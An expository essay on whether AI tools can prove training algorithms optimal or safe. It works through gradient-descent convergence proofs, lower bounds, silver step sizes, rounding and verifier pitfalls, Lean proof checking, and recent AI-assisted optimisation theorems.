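# Can AI Tools Prove That Training Algorithms Are Optimal or Safe? Proof Compared with Engineering

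## What a proof about a training algorithm would have to show

A training algorithm is the procedure that turns data into a working AI model. The model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. Training usually starts from random parameters, measures how badly the model does on some examples, changes every parameter slightly to make the model do better, and repeats this many thousands of times. The result is a trained network, a model with fixed parameters. Now that AI systems have begun to prove famous open theorems, researchers can reasonably ask whether the same tools could prove that a training algorithm is the best possible, or that the networks it produces are safe. The tools could instead be used for engineering, where people build a system, test it and repair whatever fails.

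The loss is a single number that measures how badly a model does. For a model that predicts the next word of a text, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) states the training task as minimising f(x) = (1/n) Σ fᵢ(x), where x is all the parameters together and fᵢ(x) is the loss on the i-th batch of data.

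Gradient descent is the simplest way to do this. The gradient, ∇f(x), is a list of slopes, one per parameter, and each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter alone increased. Gradient descent moves every parameter against its slope by replacing x with x − η∇f(x), where somebody has to choose η, the step size or learning rate. Most large models are trained with a refinement called Adam, which works on one batch at a time and keeps running averages of recent gradients and their squares to give each parameter its own step length.

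### A theorem small enough to check by hand

The loss f(x) = ½Lx² has one parameter, x. Its graph is a bowl with its bottom at x = 0, and the curvature L measures how sharply the sides bend upward. The slope at x is Lx, so one step of gradient descent with step size η moves x to x − ηLx, or (1 − ηL)x. Each step multiplies the parameter by 1 − ηL, so after t steps it equals (1 − ηL)ᵗ times its starting value. That power shrinks to zero exactly when 1 − ηL is strictly between −1 and 1, or equivalently when η is strictly between 0 and 2/L, which completes the proof. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives the same derivation and extends it to bowls with many parameters, where the direction of greatest curvature sets the limit.

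With L = 4, the limit on η is 0.5. At η = 0.4 the multiplier is −0.6, so a parameter that starts at 1 moves to −0.6, then 0.36, then −0.216, and after ten steps is about 0.006 from the minimum. At η = 0.6 the multiplier is −1.4, so the parameter moves to −1.4, then 1.96, then −2.744, and after ten steps is about 29 from the minimum, with the distance still growing at each step.

Testing the algorithm at η = 0.4 from x = 1 would show only that it converges at that setting from that starting point. Testing gets harder near the limit. After ten steps, the parameter is about 0.96 from the bottom at η = 0.499 and about 1.04 at η = 0.501, so a tester who stopped there could easily miss that the first setting converges and the second eventually diverges. The theorem separates the settings that converge from those that diverge, for every curvature and every starting point other than the bottom itself.

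A proof about a training algorithm has to cover every case its assumptions allow, including cases nobody will ever run, and a single counterexample refutes it. An engineer may not care about all of those cases, because an engineer needs only one system that passes its tests and can pick η = 0.4, see that the loss falls, and move on.

The curvature of a real network's loss changes during training, unlike that of a bowl with one fixed L. Cohen and colleagues trained networks by gradient descent on the full dataset and tracked the greatest curvature. It rose to 2/η, where η is the step size, and then stayed at or just above that value, where training on a true bowl would diverge. The parameters began to swing more and more widely and the loss spiked, but the loss then kept falling unevenly for the rest of the run. Smaller steps would have kept the curvature below the limit, but in one comparison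 the small step needed 3,700 iterations where a larger one needed 1,000. For standard networks on a common set of small images, Cohen and colleagues judged such steps completely unreasonable. The theorem about the bowl is still true, but it assumes constant curvature, so it can't be used to determine whether training these networks will succeed or fail. A theorem that did apply would also have to account for the noise from using one batch at a time, and for points where the slope is zero but the loss is not at its lowest. Even a proof that training reaches the lowest loss on the training data would not establish how the network behaves on new inputs.

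Whether such a theorem is true can depend on its exact wording, and Adam is the standard example. Two settings, β₁ and β₂, control how quickly its running averages forget old gradients. Reddi and colleagues, in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2019), proved that for any fixed pair with β₁ < √β₂ there is a problem on which Adam fails to reach the optimum. In one of their examples, the parameter may range from −1 to 1, and Adam moves toward the worst point in that range. The default settings, 0.9 and 0.999, satisfy the condition for failure, yet people routinely train with them successfully. Zhang and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to the order in which the settings and the problem are chosen. Reddi and colleagues fix the settings and then construct a problem on which those settings fail, whereas practitioners tune the settings to a given problem. Zhang and colleagues prove that,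 for a class of problems fixed in advance, Adam with a large enough β₂ approaches points where the gradient is zero, or at least a neighbourhood of such points. Both theorems are correct, but the statement "Adam converges" is too vague to prove or refute.

### The algorithm, the code and the trained network

A proof could be about the algorithm on paper, which works with exact real numbers, or about the code that runs it on a chip, or about the trained network that the code produces. People often call all three "the training algorithm", but a guarantee for one does not carry over to the others.

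The bowl example shows that code can fail to converge even when the algorithm provably does. With L = 4 and a small step size, η = 0.0002, the multiplier is 0.9992. The theorem guarantees convergence, and after 10,000 steps a parameter that started at 1 should be about 0.0003. If the code stores the parameter in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI training, this doesn't happen. The first step should produce 0.9992, but the nearest values BF16 can hold are 1 and roughly 0.9961, so the computer rounds the result back to 1. Every later step does the same, so the parameter stays at 1.

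Practitioners guard against this by keeping a more precise 32-bit copy of the parameters, where small changes can build up. The problem comes back in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own outputs, because a BF16 copy usually generates those outputs. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, calculate that rounding erases any change smaller than about 1/256 of a parameter's size. On one set of 64 logic puzzles, a single training step raised the accuracy of a 32-bit copy from 0.17 to 0.84, while the BF16 copy was still at 0.19 after three steps. Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding*, found 99.42% of the BF16 parameters unchanged after the first step of a run. In their experiments the main effect was slower training, and they recovered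 the speed by rounding up or down at random, with probabilities chosen so that the result is correct on average. A convergence proof that assumes exact arithmetic could not have revealed the problem, because it leaves out rounding.

Even flawless code would not determine which network comes out, because training involves random choices. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks to recognise handwritten digits, changing only the seed of the random number generator. The networks were almost equally accurate, with a mean of 99.468% and a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. Le and Cao then ran a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no change to an image below a given size can alter the network's answer. At one such size, it succeeded for 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of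 28.9 points across the networks. The sample was small, with ten networks and 100 images each. The verifier also had only five minutes per image, so it may have run out of time on some statements that were true. Even so, a proof about one of these networks gives little assurance about the others. A theorem that the algorithm converges would hold for all ten, so it would not show which ones are robust.

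The network a verifier checks can also differ from the one in use. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes how verifiers commonly work on an exported copy, and how the export can change the way the network pads its inputs or which parts of them it ignores. The certificate is then valid for a different computation from the one in use. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) presents networks that are harmless in exact arithmetic but misbehave when they detect the precision or order of the machine's operations. These networks misled every verifier tested. The result shows that the verifiers' proofs do not rule out such failures, but not that the failures are common in deployed networks, since ordinary networks contain no such mechanism.

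### What a proof assistant checks

Human referees can miss errors in a long proof, and AI systems produce very long ones. A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. The most important one here is Lean, which is also a programming language. Lean has a small program called the kernel that only checks proofs against the rules of logic. Every proof must pass this check, whether it came from a person, a search program or a language model's guess. According to the Lean manual, this is why mistakes in the tools that search for proofs do not make a checked proof less reliable.

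The same Lean manual warns that the software can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement the user intended. The theorem about the bowl should begin "for every η between 0 and 2/L". If somebody types "for some η" instead, the result is still true and Lean will still accept a proof of it, but it is almost worthless. Worse, if somebody adds the assumption that η is also greater than 2/L, no number satisfies both conditions, and Lean would accept a proof of any conclusion, because anything follows from contradictory assumptions.

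Good mathematicians make mistakes of this kind too. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved in Lean problem 124 on a list of questions posed by Paul Erdős. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, replying to Nguyễn (2025) in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, wanted somebody who knew the problem to confirm the formal statement before everyone got excited. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes a comment in which Terence Tao explains that Erdős had left a key hypothesis out of one version, which made that version a consequence of a known result. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean certified "both the statement and the proof" when they vouched for the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

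The software around the kernel can also fail. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, exploited a case where Lean's compiled code and its logical definitions gave different answers about the same piece of text. This contradiction made it possible to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and Lean showed its usual check marks beside the proof. A command that lists a proof's assumptions exposed the trick, and Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days. They recommend a stricter tool for proofs from untrusted sources, including unreviewed AI output. The tool compares the theorem with a trusted copy of the statement, which a person still has to get right, and rechecks the proof with several independent kernels.

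Ordinary software offers the clearest example of how much a checked proof guarantees. Early in 2026, AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file-compression library in Lean, and proved that compressing and then decompressing any input under one gigabyte returns the original exactly. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), emphasized in *Lean* that this was proved rather than tested. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer set another AI agent to attack the library with 105 million automated test runs. The agent found no memory errors in the library's own code, a remarkable result for this kind of program. It did find one in Lean's runtime, which every Lean program relies on and which is assumed to be correct. It could also crash the part of the library that reads archive files, about which nobody had proved anything.

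### Four questions inside "tractable"

Someone who asks whether it is tractable to prove things about training algorithms may be asking any of four questions, which can have different answers. Can anyone write the statement down? Does a proof of it exist? Can anyone find that proof with an acceptable amount of effort? Does the result apply to the system in use?

The statement about the bowl took one line to write down. "This network will never deceive its users" is harder to state mathematically, because a proof would first need a specification, a mathematical statement of what counts as deceiving.

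Even a clear statement has no valid proof if it is false. For example, no search will find a valid proof that gradient descent converges at η = 0.6 when L = 4, or that Adam with its default settings reaches the optimum on every problem.

The effort behind existing proofs varies widely. Aristotle took hours to prove its version of the Erdős problem. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) reports that the lean-zip project took about 660 AI sessions over two months. Whether that is acceptable depends on how long the proved object will stay in use. Two months seems short for a compression library that people may run for decades, but long for a training recipe that its developers expect to replace within that time.

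Whether the result applies depends partly on facts about the world. The assumptions behind a proof can change after people start using the system, as the newsletter Computer Things points out. Dropping an assumption lets the proof cover more cases, but it also makes the proof harder and limits what it can establish. An AI system that found proofs a thousand times faster would ease this tradeoff, because provers could work with weaker assumptions, and it would also expose false statements sooner. But it could not determine from logic alone how the curvature of a real network's loss behaves during training, which Cohen and colleagues had to measure by training networks.

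## What "optimal" means for a training algorithm

Someone who calls a training algorithm optimal could be making any of five claims, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

1. The algorithm converges. With enough steps it gets as close as anyone likes to a minimum of the loss, or at least to a point where the gradient is zero. Theorems of this kind exist for many standard algorithms, under assumptions about the loss.
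2. It converges at a stated rate. After k steps the error is below some formula in k, such as 1/k or 1/k². Theorems exist here too, under similar assumptions.
3. It is minimax optimal on a class of problems, which means that no other algorithm has a better worst case on that class. Mathematicians have proved this for some algorithms on convex losses, which have no dips apart from the lowest one.
4. It finds the global minimum, the lowest loss that any setting of the parameters gives. On a convex loss this follows once the loss converges to its minimum. For neural networks, theorems cover only special cases.
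5. It makes the best use of compute on real data. Nobody has a theorem for this, although it is the claim that matters most to somebody paying for a training run.

### A guarantee for every convex loss

A function is convex if its graph never goes below its tangents. It is L-smooth if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, which limits how sharply the graph can bend. The one-parameter function ½Lx² has both properties, as do infinitely many other functions with any number of parameters. One short proof covers all of them.

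Let x₀ be the starting point, x\* a point where the loss is lowest, and R the distance between them. Let gᵢ be the gradient at xᵢ. Gradient descent with step size 1/L then moves from xᵢ to xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − gᵢ/L. Because the loss is L-smooth, each step lowers it by a definite amount:

f(xᵢ₊₁) ≤ f(xᵢ) − ‖gᵢ‖²/(2L).

Because the loss is convex, the tangent at xᵢ lies on or below the graph at x\*, which gives

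f(xᵢ) ≤ f(x\*) + gᵢ·(xᵢ − x\*).

Substituting the second inequality into the first and rearranging the squares gives

f(xᵢ₊₁) − f(x\*) ≤ (L/2)(‖xᵢ − x\*‖² − ‖xᵢ₊₁ − x\*‖²).

Now add this up over k steps. On the right, everything cancels except the first and last distances, so the total is at most LR²/2. On the left are k errors, and the last is the smallest because the loss never rises. So k times the last error is at most LR²/2, or

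f(xₖ) − f(x\*) ≤ LR²/(2k).

*Optimization in Theory and Practice* (Wright, 2025) gives essentially this argument. *First-Order Methods for Smooth Convex Optimization in Isabelle/HOL* (Lyu, 2026) proves the 1/k rate in Isabelle, a proof assistant like Lean.

### How much faster any method could be

In 1983 Yurii Nesterov found a faster method by adding momentum, which carries each step a little further in the direction of the previous one. Jang and Ryu (2025), in *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method*, write it as two updates, which in one common version are

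xₖ₊₁ = yₖ − ∇f(yₖ)/L and yₖ₊₁ = xₖ₊₁ + (k/(k+3))(xₖ₊₁ − xₖ).

The proof uses a weighted sum of the error in the loss and the squared distance from an auxiliary point to the minimum. The sum starts at LR²/2 and never increases. After k steps the weight on the error has grown to ((k+1)/2)², so the error is at most 2LR²/(k+1)².

That rate applies to the loss and doesn't show that the parameters converge. A convex loss can have many equally good minima, and for 42 years nobody proved that the parameters settle on one of them instead of drifting forever. Jang and Ryu proved in October 2025, with heavy help from ChatGPT, that they do.

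Could another method do much better than Nesterov's? A lower bound answers this by constructing a problem that is hard for every method of a given type. Ye and Liu (2026), in *Silver Rate Is (Almost) Optimal for Gradient Descent*, restate Nesterov's example, which has L = 1 and uses a chain of d parameters:

f(x) = ⅛[(1 − x₁)² + (x₁ − x₂)² + … + (x_{d−1} − x_d)² + x_d²].

The loss is smallest when the parameters decrease evenly from 1 to 0 along the chain. Suppose the method starts with every parameter at zero and moves only along combinations of the gradients it has computed. At the start, the loss has a nonzero slope only in x₁, so the first step can change only x₁. The slope in x₂ can then become nonzero, so the second step can change x₂ as well. Each step reaches at most one more parameter, so after k steps every parameter beyond the k-th is still zero.

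The method can then do no better than a loss of 1/(8(k+1)), which it reaches by spreading the descent from 1 to 0 over the first k + 1 links. If the chain has d = 2k + 1 parameters, the true minimum spreads the descent over 2k + 2 links and has half that loss. The error is therefore at least 1/(16(k+1)). The squared distance R² from the start to the minimum is at most 2(k+1)/3, so the error is at least 3R²/(32(k+1)²), or 3LR²/(32(k+1)²) for general L.

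The argument requires at least 2k + 1 parameters. *Lectures on optimization* (2026) explains that this condition is essential because better methods exist when there are few parameters. For example, the conjugate gradient method reaches the exact minimum of a quadratic loss like this one in at most d steps. Large networks usually have far more parameters than training steps, so they meet the size condition, but they don't meet the convexity condition.

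For L = R = 1 and k = 100, the three formulas give these values:

| | Formula | Error after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, at most | LR²/(2k) | 0.005 |
| Nesterov's method, at most | 2LR²/(k+1)² | 0.000196 |
| Any method of this type, on its hardest problem, at least | 3LR²/(32(k+1)²) | 0.0000092 |

Gradient descent would need about 2,550 steps for its bound to match the one Nesterov's method has after 100. Nesterov's bound is about 21 times the lower bound for every k. Nesterov's method is optimal by Wright's definition, which requires only that an algorithm's upper bound be within a constant multiple of the lower bound. The method could still be up to about 21 times worse than the best possible one, or the lower bound could be too low.

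### Computing the worst case

To settle this, researchers needed the exact worst case of an algorithm. Drori and Teboulle found a way to compute it, called performance estimation. They treated finding the worst case as an optimisation problem over all convex L-smooth functions, where the solution is the function that leaves the algorithm with the largest error after k steps.

The difficulty is that there are infinitely many functions to search. But the algorithm uses only the gradients at the points it visits, so a finite list is enough. The list holds each point xᵢ with its gradient gᵢ and loss fᵢ, and includes the minimum. Taylor, Hendrickx and Glineur (2015), in *Smooth Strongly Convex Interpolation and Exact Worst-case Performance of First-order Methods*, showed that nothing is lost by this replacement. Some convex L-smooth function fits the list exactly when every pair of entries satisfies

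fᵢ ≥ fⱼ + gⱼ·(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖²/(2L).

The vectors appear in these conditions only through their dot products with one another, so the dot products can replace the vectors as the unknowns. They form a square table, or matrix, with 102 rows when k = 100. A symmetric matrix holds the dot products of real vectors exactly when it is positive semidefinite, a property that extends "not negative" from numbers to matrices. When the step sizes are fixed in advance, the error and all the conditions are linear in the unknowns, so the problem becomes a semidefinite program, a type of problem that standard software solves well. *PEPit* (Goujaud, Moucer and colleagues, 2022) automates this translation, so a user can write the algorithm almost as if to run it and get back its worst case.

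The solution also suggests how to prove the bound, because it includes a weight for each inequality, and adding up the inequalities with those weights gives the bound. Somebody still has to turn the computed decimals into formulas that hold for every k. For gradient descent with step size 1/L, the exact worst case is LR²/(4k+2), or about 0.0025LR² after 100 steps. The bound from the short proof above is therefore about twice the worst possible error.

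Once a computer can find the worst case of one algorithm, it can also search for the algorithm whose worst case is smallest. *Branch-and-Bound Performance Estimation Programming* (2022) describes this as an inner problem over functions inside an outer problem over methods. According to *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research*, the first major success came when Drori and Teboulle found the numerical coefficients of a new method and Kim and Fessler then worked out the formulas behind them. This optimised gradient method adds a second momentum term to Nesterov's method. Its guaranteed error after 100 steps is just under 0.0001, about half that of Nesterov's method.

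Drori (2016), in *The exact information-based complexity of smooth convex minimization*, then proved a lower bound that equals the worst case of the optimised gradient method. So when there are enough parameters, no method that relies on loss values and gradients can improve on that method's worst-case guarantee. This makes it exactly minimax optimal, with no unknown constant. The earlier lower bound of 0.0000092 was about ten times too low.

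### A mistaken belief about step sizes

Until recently, most researchers believed that plain gradient descent could not beat the 1/k rate on convex losses with any choice of step sizes, and that a faster rate required momentum or some other change to the method. Bok and Altschuler (2024) call this belief folklore in *Accelerating Proximal Gradient Descent via Silver Stepsizes*. David Young showed in 1953 that varying the step sizes helps on quadratic losses, but for decades nobody proved that any step-size rule improved on constant steps for a broader class of losses.

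Altschuler and Parrilo (2023) proved the belief wrong in *Acceleration by Stepsize Hedging II*. For L = 1, the i-th step size in their schedule is 1 + ρ^(ν(i)−1), where ρ = 1 + √2 ≈ 2.414 is the silver ratio and ν(i) is the number of times 2 divides i. The first seven steps are about 1.41, 2, 1.41, 3.41, 1.41, 2 and 1.41, and the eighth is 6.83. Gradient descent with a constant step size above 2 diverges on the function ½x², yet this schedule includes arbitrarily large steps if it runs long enough.

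It works because long and short steps do badly on different functions, and no single convex function can be the worst case for both. On the bowl ½x², a step of size h multiplies the parameter by 1 − h. The step of 3.41 therefore more than doubles the distance to the minimum, but each step of 1.41 cuts it to 41%, and all seven steps together cut it to about 7%. On a long, gentle slope, the danger is too little progress. There the seven silver steps cover 13.07 units for each unit of slope, while seven steps of size 1 cover 7.

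The proof of the 1/k rate could not have revealed this, because it measures each step's progress separately and relies on the loss never rising. The silver schedule sometimes raises the loss to benefit later steps. Bok and Altschuler note that no analysis of separate steps can show a benefit from varying their sizes. Performance estimation considers all the steps together, and numerical searches based on it had already found schedules with occasional long steps.

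With silver steps, the error after n steps is at most about 0.43LR²/n^1.27 when n is one less than a power of two. For L = R = 1 and n = 1,023, that is 0.000064. A bound in Ye and Liu shows that no constant step size can guarantee an error below about 0.00012 in the same case. Nesterov's method, which uses momentum, guarantees 0.0000019, so anyone who can use momentum has little reason to prefer silver steps. Wright considers the practical implications of silver steps unclear.

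In November 2026 Jeong and Hong, in *Silver rate is sharp for gradient descent*, proved with AI assistance that no step-size schedule fixed in advance can beat the silver rate by more than a constant factor. The silver schedule is therefore optimal, up to that constant, among preset step sizes for plain gradient descent. The optimised gradient method is much faster, but both can be called optimal because it is compared with a larger set of methods, all those that use gradients.

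### When the loss is not convex

The loss of a neural network is not convex, as a network with two parameters shows. Suppose the network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and training should make it turn an input of 1 into an output of 1. The squared error is (w₁w₂ − 1)². It is zero at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so if the loss were convex, it would also be zero at their midpoint, (0, 0), but there it is 1. The gradient at (0, 0) is zero, so gradient descent starting there would not move.

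The first inequality in the proof for convex losses did not use convexity, so it still holds for any L-smooth loss. Each step lowers the loss by at least ‖gᵢ‖²/(2L), and the loss cannot fall below some lowest value f̄. If every gradient stayed large, the loss would eventually have to fall below f̄. Working this out gives

smallest ‖gᵢ‖ over k steps ≤ √(2L(f(x₀) − f̄)/k).

With L = 1 and an initial loss 1 above the lowest value, at least one of the first 100 points has a gradient no larger than 0.14. Guaranteeing a gradient ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many steps. This is the standard guarantee for non-convex losses, and the point (0, 0) in the example satisfies it because the gradient there is zero, even though the answer is wrong. Even this guarantee assumes a step size of at most 1/L, and training exceeded that limit in Cohen and colleagues' experiments.

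Wright describes a stronger theorem, that gradient descent from a random start almost never converges to a point like (0, 0), from which the loss falls in some direction. In the example, a run that starts at exactly (0.5, −0.5) with a small step size ends at (0, 0), but a slight change to the start lets it escape. A run that avoids such points can still end in a dip that is lower than its surroundings but higher than the global minimum.

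To guarantee the global minimum, a theorem needs a stronger assumption. One of the best known is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition,

‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ 2α(f(x) − f(x\*)) for some α > 0.

Under this condition the gradient can be small only where the loss is close to its lowest value, which excludes points like (0, 0). Together with the same inequality, the condition implies that each step of size 1/L multiplies the error by at most 1 − α/L. *Lectures on optimization* notes that the condition holds for certain models with more parameters than they need to fit their data. Somebody has to prove that it holds for a given network, and without this or similar structure, finding the global minimum is intractable in general.

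The history of Adam shows how little engineers have depended on such theorems. Kingma and Ba introduced the algorithm in 2014 with a proof of convergence for convex losses. In 2018 Reddi and colleagues found a mistake in the proof, in the same work that gave the counterexamples to Adam. The proof required that the step length for each parameter never grow. But Adam divides by its average of squared gradients, so the step length grows again as an old, large gradient fades from that average. Reddi and colleagues proposed a variant that keeps the largest average so far, which repairs the proof, but engineers mostly kept using the original. The proof covered only convex losses, so neither the proof nor its failure was much evidence of how Adam would behave on a neural network.

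### Optimal for which problems?

All the optimality results so far apply to a specified class of problems. The no-free-lunch theorem, which Wolpert and Macready proved for optimisation in 1997, shows why this restriction is necessary. Averaged over all possible functions on a finite set, every algorithm that never checks the same point twice performs equally well.

To see why, suppose a function assigns 0 or 1 to each of three points, and an algorithm checks the points one at a time, looking for a 0. Whichever point it checks first, it finds a 0 in four of the eight possible functions. By the second check it has succeeded in six, and by the third in seven, since one function has no 0. The order of checking cannot change these numbers, because the values already seen give no information about the others. Likewise, if every labelling of the unseen examples is equally likely, no training algorithm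 can predict their labels better than chance.

Almost every function in this average is patternless noise, unlike the functions in real problems. Algorithms no longer perform equally once we assume that the loss is convex, because the gradient at one point then gives information about where the minimum lies. Some training algorithms can therefore be better than others in practice despite the theorem, but a proof of optimality has to start from an assumption about which problems will occur.

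That assumption is missing for the claim about compute and real data. Nobody has a mathematical description of human text, for example, that is accurate enough to prove which algorithm learns it best. The theorem would also have to count computing time instead of steps, which Wright points out can take very different amounts of time, and cover performance on new inputs, not just the training loss. Engineers instead run the candidate algorithms on the same data with the same budget and keep the one that performs best, which gives them an answer for the cases they tried.

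### A provably optimal algorithm that nobody can use

In 1973, Leonid Levin described an algorithm that is close to optimal for every problem whose answers are easy to check. Training is such a problem if the goal is to find parameters whose loss is below some target, because a computer can check a candidate by computing its loss.

Levin's universal search runs every possible program at once and checks each program's output. A program of ℓ bits gets about 1/2^ℓ of the available time, so shorter programs get more. Suppose some training program of ℓ bits, perhaps one that nobody has thought of yet, would find good enough parameters in time t, including the check. Levin's search would then succeed within about 2^ℓ × t. Because the factor 2^ℓ depends only on the program, not on the size of the problem, Levin's search is as fast as the best program, up to a constant factor.

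The proof is correct, but the constant makes the algorithm useless. A 100-bit program is about as long as twelve characters of text. If it solved the problem in a millionth of a second, Levin's search could need 2¹⁰⁰ times as long, which is about 40 million billion years. Practical training programs are far longer, and every extra bit doubles the factor. Nesterov's method is also optimal only up to a constant factor, but that factor is at most 21.

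## What AI tools have proved about optimisation algorithms

In August 2025 an AI model improved one constant in a known result about gradient descent. Within a year, another model found a lower bound that narrowed a gap open since 1996. Most of the optimisation theorems proved with AI tools concern convex losses, and most settle questions that researchers had already stated precisely. The few about neural networks, Adam or other optimisers in current use are weaker, or AI contributed less to them.

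### A better constant for gradient descent

In August 2025, Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, gave GPT-5 Pro an open question from a paper by Guy Barzilai, Ohad Shamir and Moslem Zamani about gradient descent on a convex, L-smooth loss. Plotting the loss after each step and joining the points gives a curve, and the question was which step sizes guarantee that this curve is convex. If it is, no step lowers the loss by more than the step before, so a run that has slowed down cannot speed up again. The first version of the paper proved that the curve is convex for step sizes up to 1/L and gave examples where it is not for step sizes above 1.75/L. GPT-5 Pro proved that it is convex for step sizes up to 1.5/L, and Bubeck checked the proof by hand.

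The result follows from the inequality used in performance estimation, fᵢ ≥ fⱼ + gⱼ·(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖²/(2L). Applying it to the first step, and plain convexity to the second, gives

(f₀ − f₁) − (f₁ − f₂) ≥ η g₁·(g₀ − g₁) + ‖g₀ − g₁‖²/(2L).

Adding the inequality for x₀ and x₁ to the same inequality with the points swapped gives η g₀·(g₀ − g₁) ≥ ‖g₀ − g₁‖²/L. The term η g₁·(g₀ − g₁) is therefore at least (1/L − η)‖g₀ − g₁‖², and

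(f₀ − f₁) − (f₁ − f₂) ≥ (1.5/L − η)‖g₀ − g₁‖².

The right side is never negative when η is at most 1.5/L, so the second step cannot lower the loss by more than the first. The same holds for every later pair of consecutive steps.

However, Barzilai, Shamir and Zamani had already posted a revision that proved convexity up to 1.75/L, and their examples show that this is the exact limit. GPT-5 Pro's proof improved on the paper's first version but not on the revision.

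### Forty-two years of Nesterov's method

Jang and Ryu used ChatGPT to work on what was then an open question, whether the parameters in Nesterov's method settle on one minimum. They began with a simplified version in which the steps become infinitely small and the method turns into a differential equation. ChatGPT produced many arguments, about 80% of them wrong. Jang and Ryu discarded the errors, kept a list of established facts, and asked the model to develop any idea that looked new, even if it was only partly right. They also decided when to give up on an approach. ChatGPT eventually produced the final argument, and extending it to Nesterov's actual method was fairly easy.

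The proof reuses the weighted sum behind the 1/k² rate. For any minimum a, the sum

tₖ₋₁²(f(xₖ) − f(a)) + (L/2)‖zₖ − a‖²

never increases, where zₖ is the auxiliary point and the weights tₖ grow no faster than k. Because it cannot fall below zero, it converges. Suppose the parameters kept returning close to two different minima, a and b. If we subtract the sum for b from the sum for a, the loss terms cancel, so Dₖ = ‖zₖ − a‖² − ‖zₖ − b‖² must converge too.

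Let hₖ be the same difference with the parameters xₖ in place of zₖ. The update rule links the two:

hₖ₊₁ + (tₖ − 1)(hₖ₊₁ − hₖ) = Dₖ₊₁.

A known lemma then implies that hₖ converges. But hₖ is close to −‖a − b‖² whenever the parameters are near a, and close to +‖a − b‖² whenever they are near b, so it can converge only if a and b are the same point.

The argument is short enough for a person to check. Jang and Ryu announced the simplified result on 21 October 2025 and the full one on 24 October. That same day, Boţ, Fadili and Nguyen sent them a manuscript that built on the first announcement and independently proved the full result. ChatGPT failed to answer a related question: whether the path always stays bounded when the differential equation has less friction. Jang and Ryu suggested several approaches, tried the problem themselves, and left it open.

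### A lower bound from loss values alone

By July 2026, a model could do much more of the work. In *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization*, Kerger (2026) studies how many exact loss evaluations a method needs to get within ε₀/√d of the minimum loss without using gradients, where ε₀ is a small constant. The method can evaluate the loss at any point. The loss is a convex function of d parameters restricted to a ball of radius 1. It may have sharp corners, but its values at any two points differ by at most the distance between them.

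Protasov showed in 1996 that about d² function values are enough, apart from logarithmic factors. The best known lower bound was of order d until Kerger's theorem raised it to a constant times d²/log(d+1) for every deterministic method, even one with unlimited memory and computing time. With gradients, order d queries suffice for the same accuracy, so deterministic methods that use only function values need more queries by a factor of at least order d/log(d+1).

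The hard examples are losses of the form

f(x, z) = maxᵢ {½xᵢ + wᵢ·z},

where x and z each hold m = d/2 parameters and each of the m vectors wᵢ holds m hidden numbers. There are m² hidden numbers, and each query returns one number, which suggests that a method needs about m² queries. This is not yet a proof, because a single real number has infinitely many digits and could in principle encode all the hidden ones.

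The proof therefore uses an adversary that keeps, for each hidden vector wᵢ, a set of candidates consistent with every answer so far, instead of fixing the vector in advance. Each new answer either lowers the dimension of one set by one or removes at most a fraction 1/(4m) of the volume of the sets. If the method stops too early, many of the sets are still wide in a shared direction. Placing the hidden vectors for those sets all at one end or all at the other gives two losses that match every answer but have minima far apart, so any point the method returns is wrong for at least one of them.

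Kerger writes that the AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, "solved the problem, not the author of this paper". Kerger adapted a prompt that OpenAI had used on a graph theory problem. It included instructions to assume that a full solution was obtainable, run up to 64 agents at once on different approaches, and assign agents to look for flaws in each proposed proof. It also listed arguments that would not count, such as any that rounded the exact answers. After 148 minutes the model had a proof for accuracy d⁻⁴, which also works for d⁻³. Kerger then gave the model that proof and a similar prompt, and after another 230 minutes it reached the d^(−1/2) result.

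Lean has checked only the d⁻³ version. The d^(−1/2) version is stronger, because a method might need d² values to reach a very fine accuracy but far fewer to reach a coarse one. Kerger checked its proof by hand. Formalising that proof would be a much larger job, largely because Lean's libraries lack the convex geometry it uses.

### How much help the models needed

Other results from 2026 suggest that a model may have most of a proof and still need someone to supply the right facts. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* (2026) studies whether an algorithm for two-sided problems, in which one side minimises and the other maximises, converges at its final step. Its single author had worked on the question on and off since 2022. Two versions of ChatGPT suggested the right approach but could not complete the proof, whatever prompt the author tried. The author then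 wrote down everything already known about the problem and gave the file to ChatGPT Pro, which finished the proof. The author notes that one easy lemma seems essential, and that ChatGPT could derive it when asked the right question.

Models also make errors that are easy to overlook in a long derivation. *Improved Convergence Rates for Stochastic Multi-Gradient Descent which Close the Gap: A Proof by AI* (2026) compares its proof with homework submissions that students wrote with language models. Two submissions took the same route, but only one finished calculating the rate. One of the flawed submissions applied an inequality for exact gradients to noisy ones and left out the resulting error. Another assumed without proof that the parameters had a point to converge towards.

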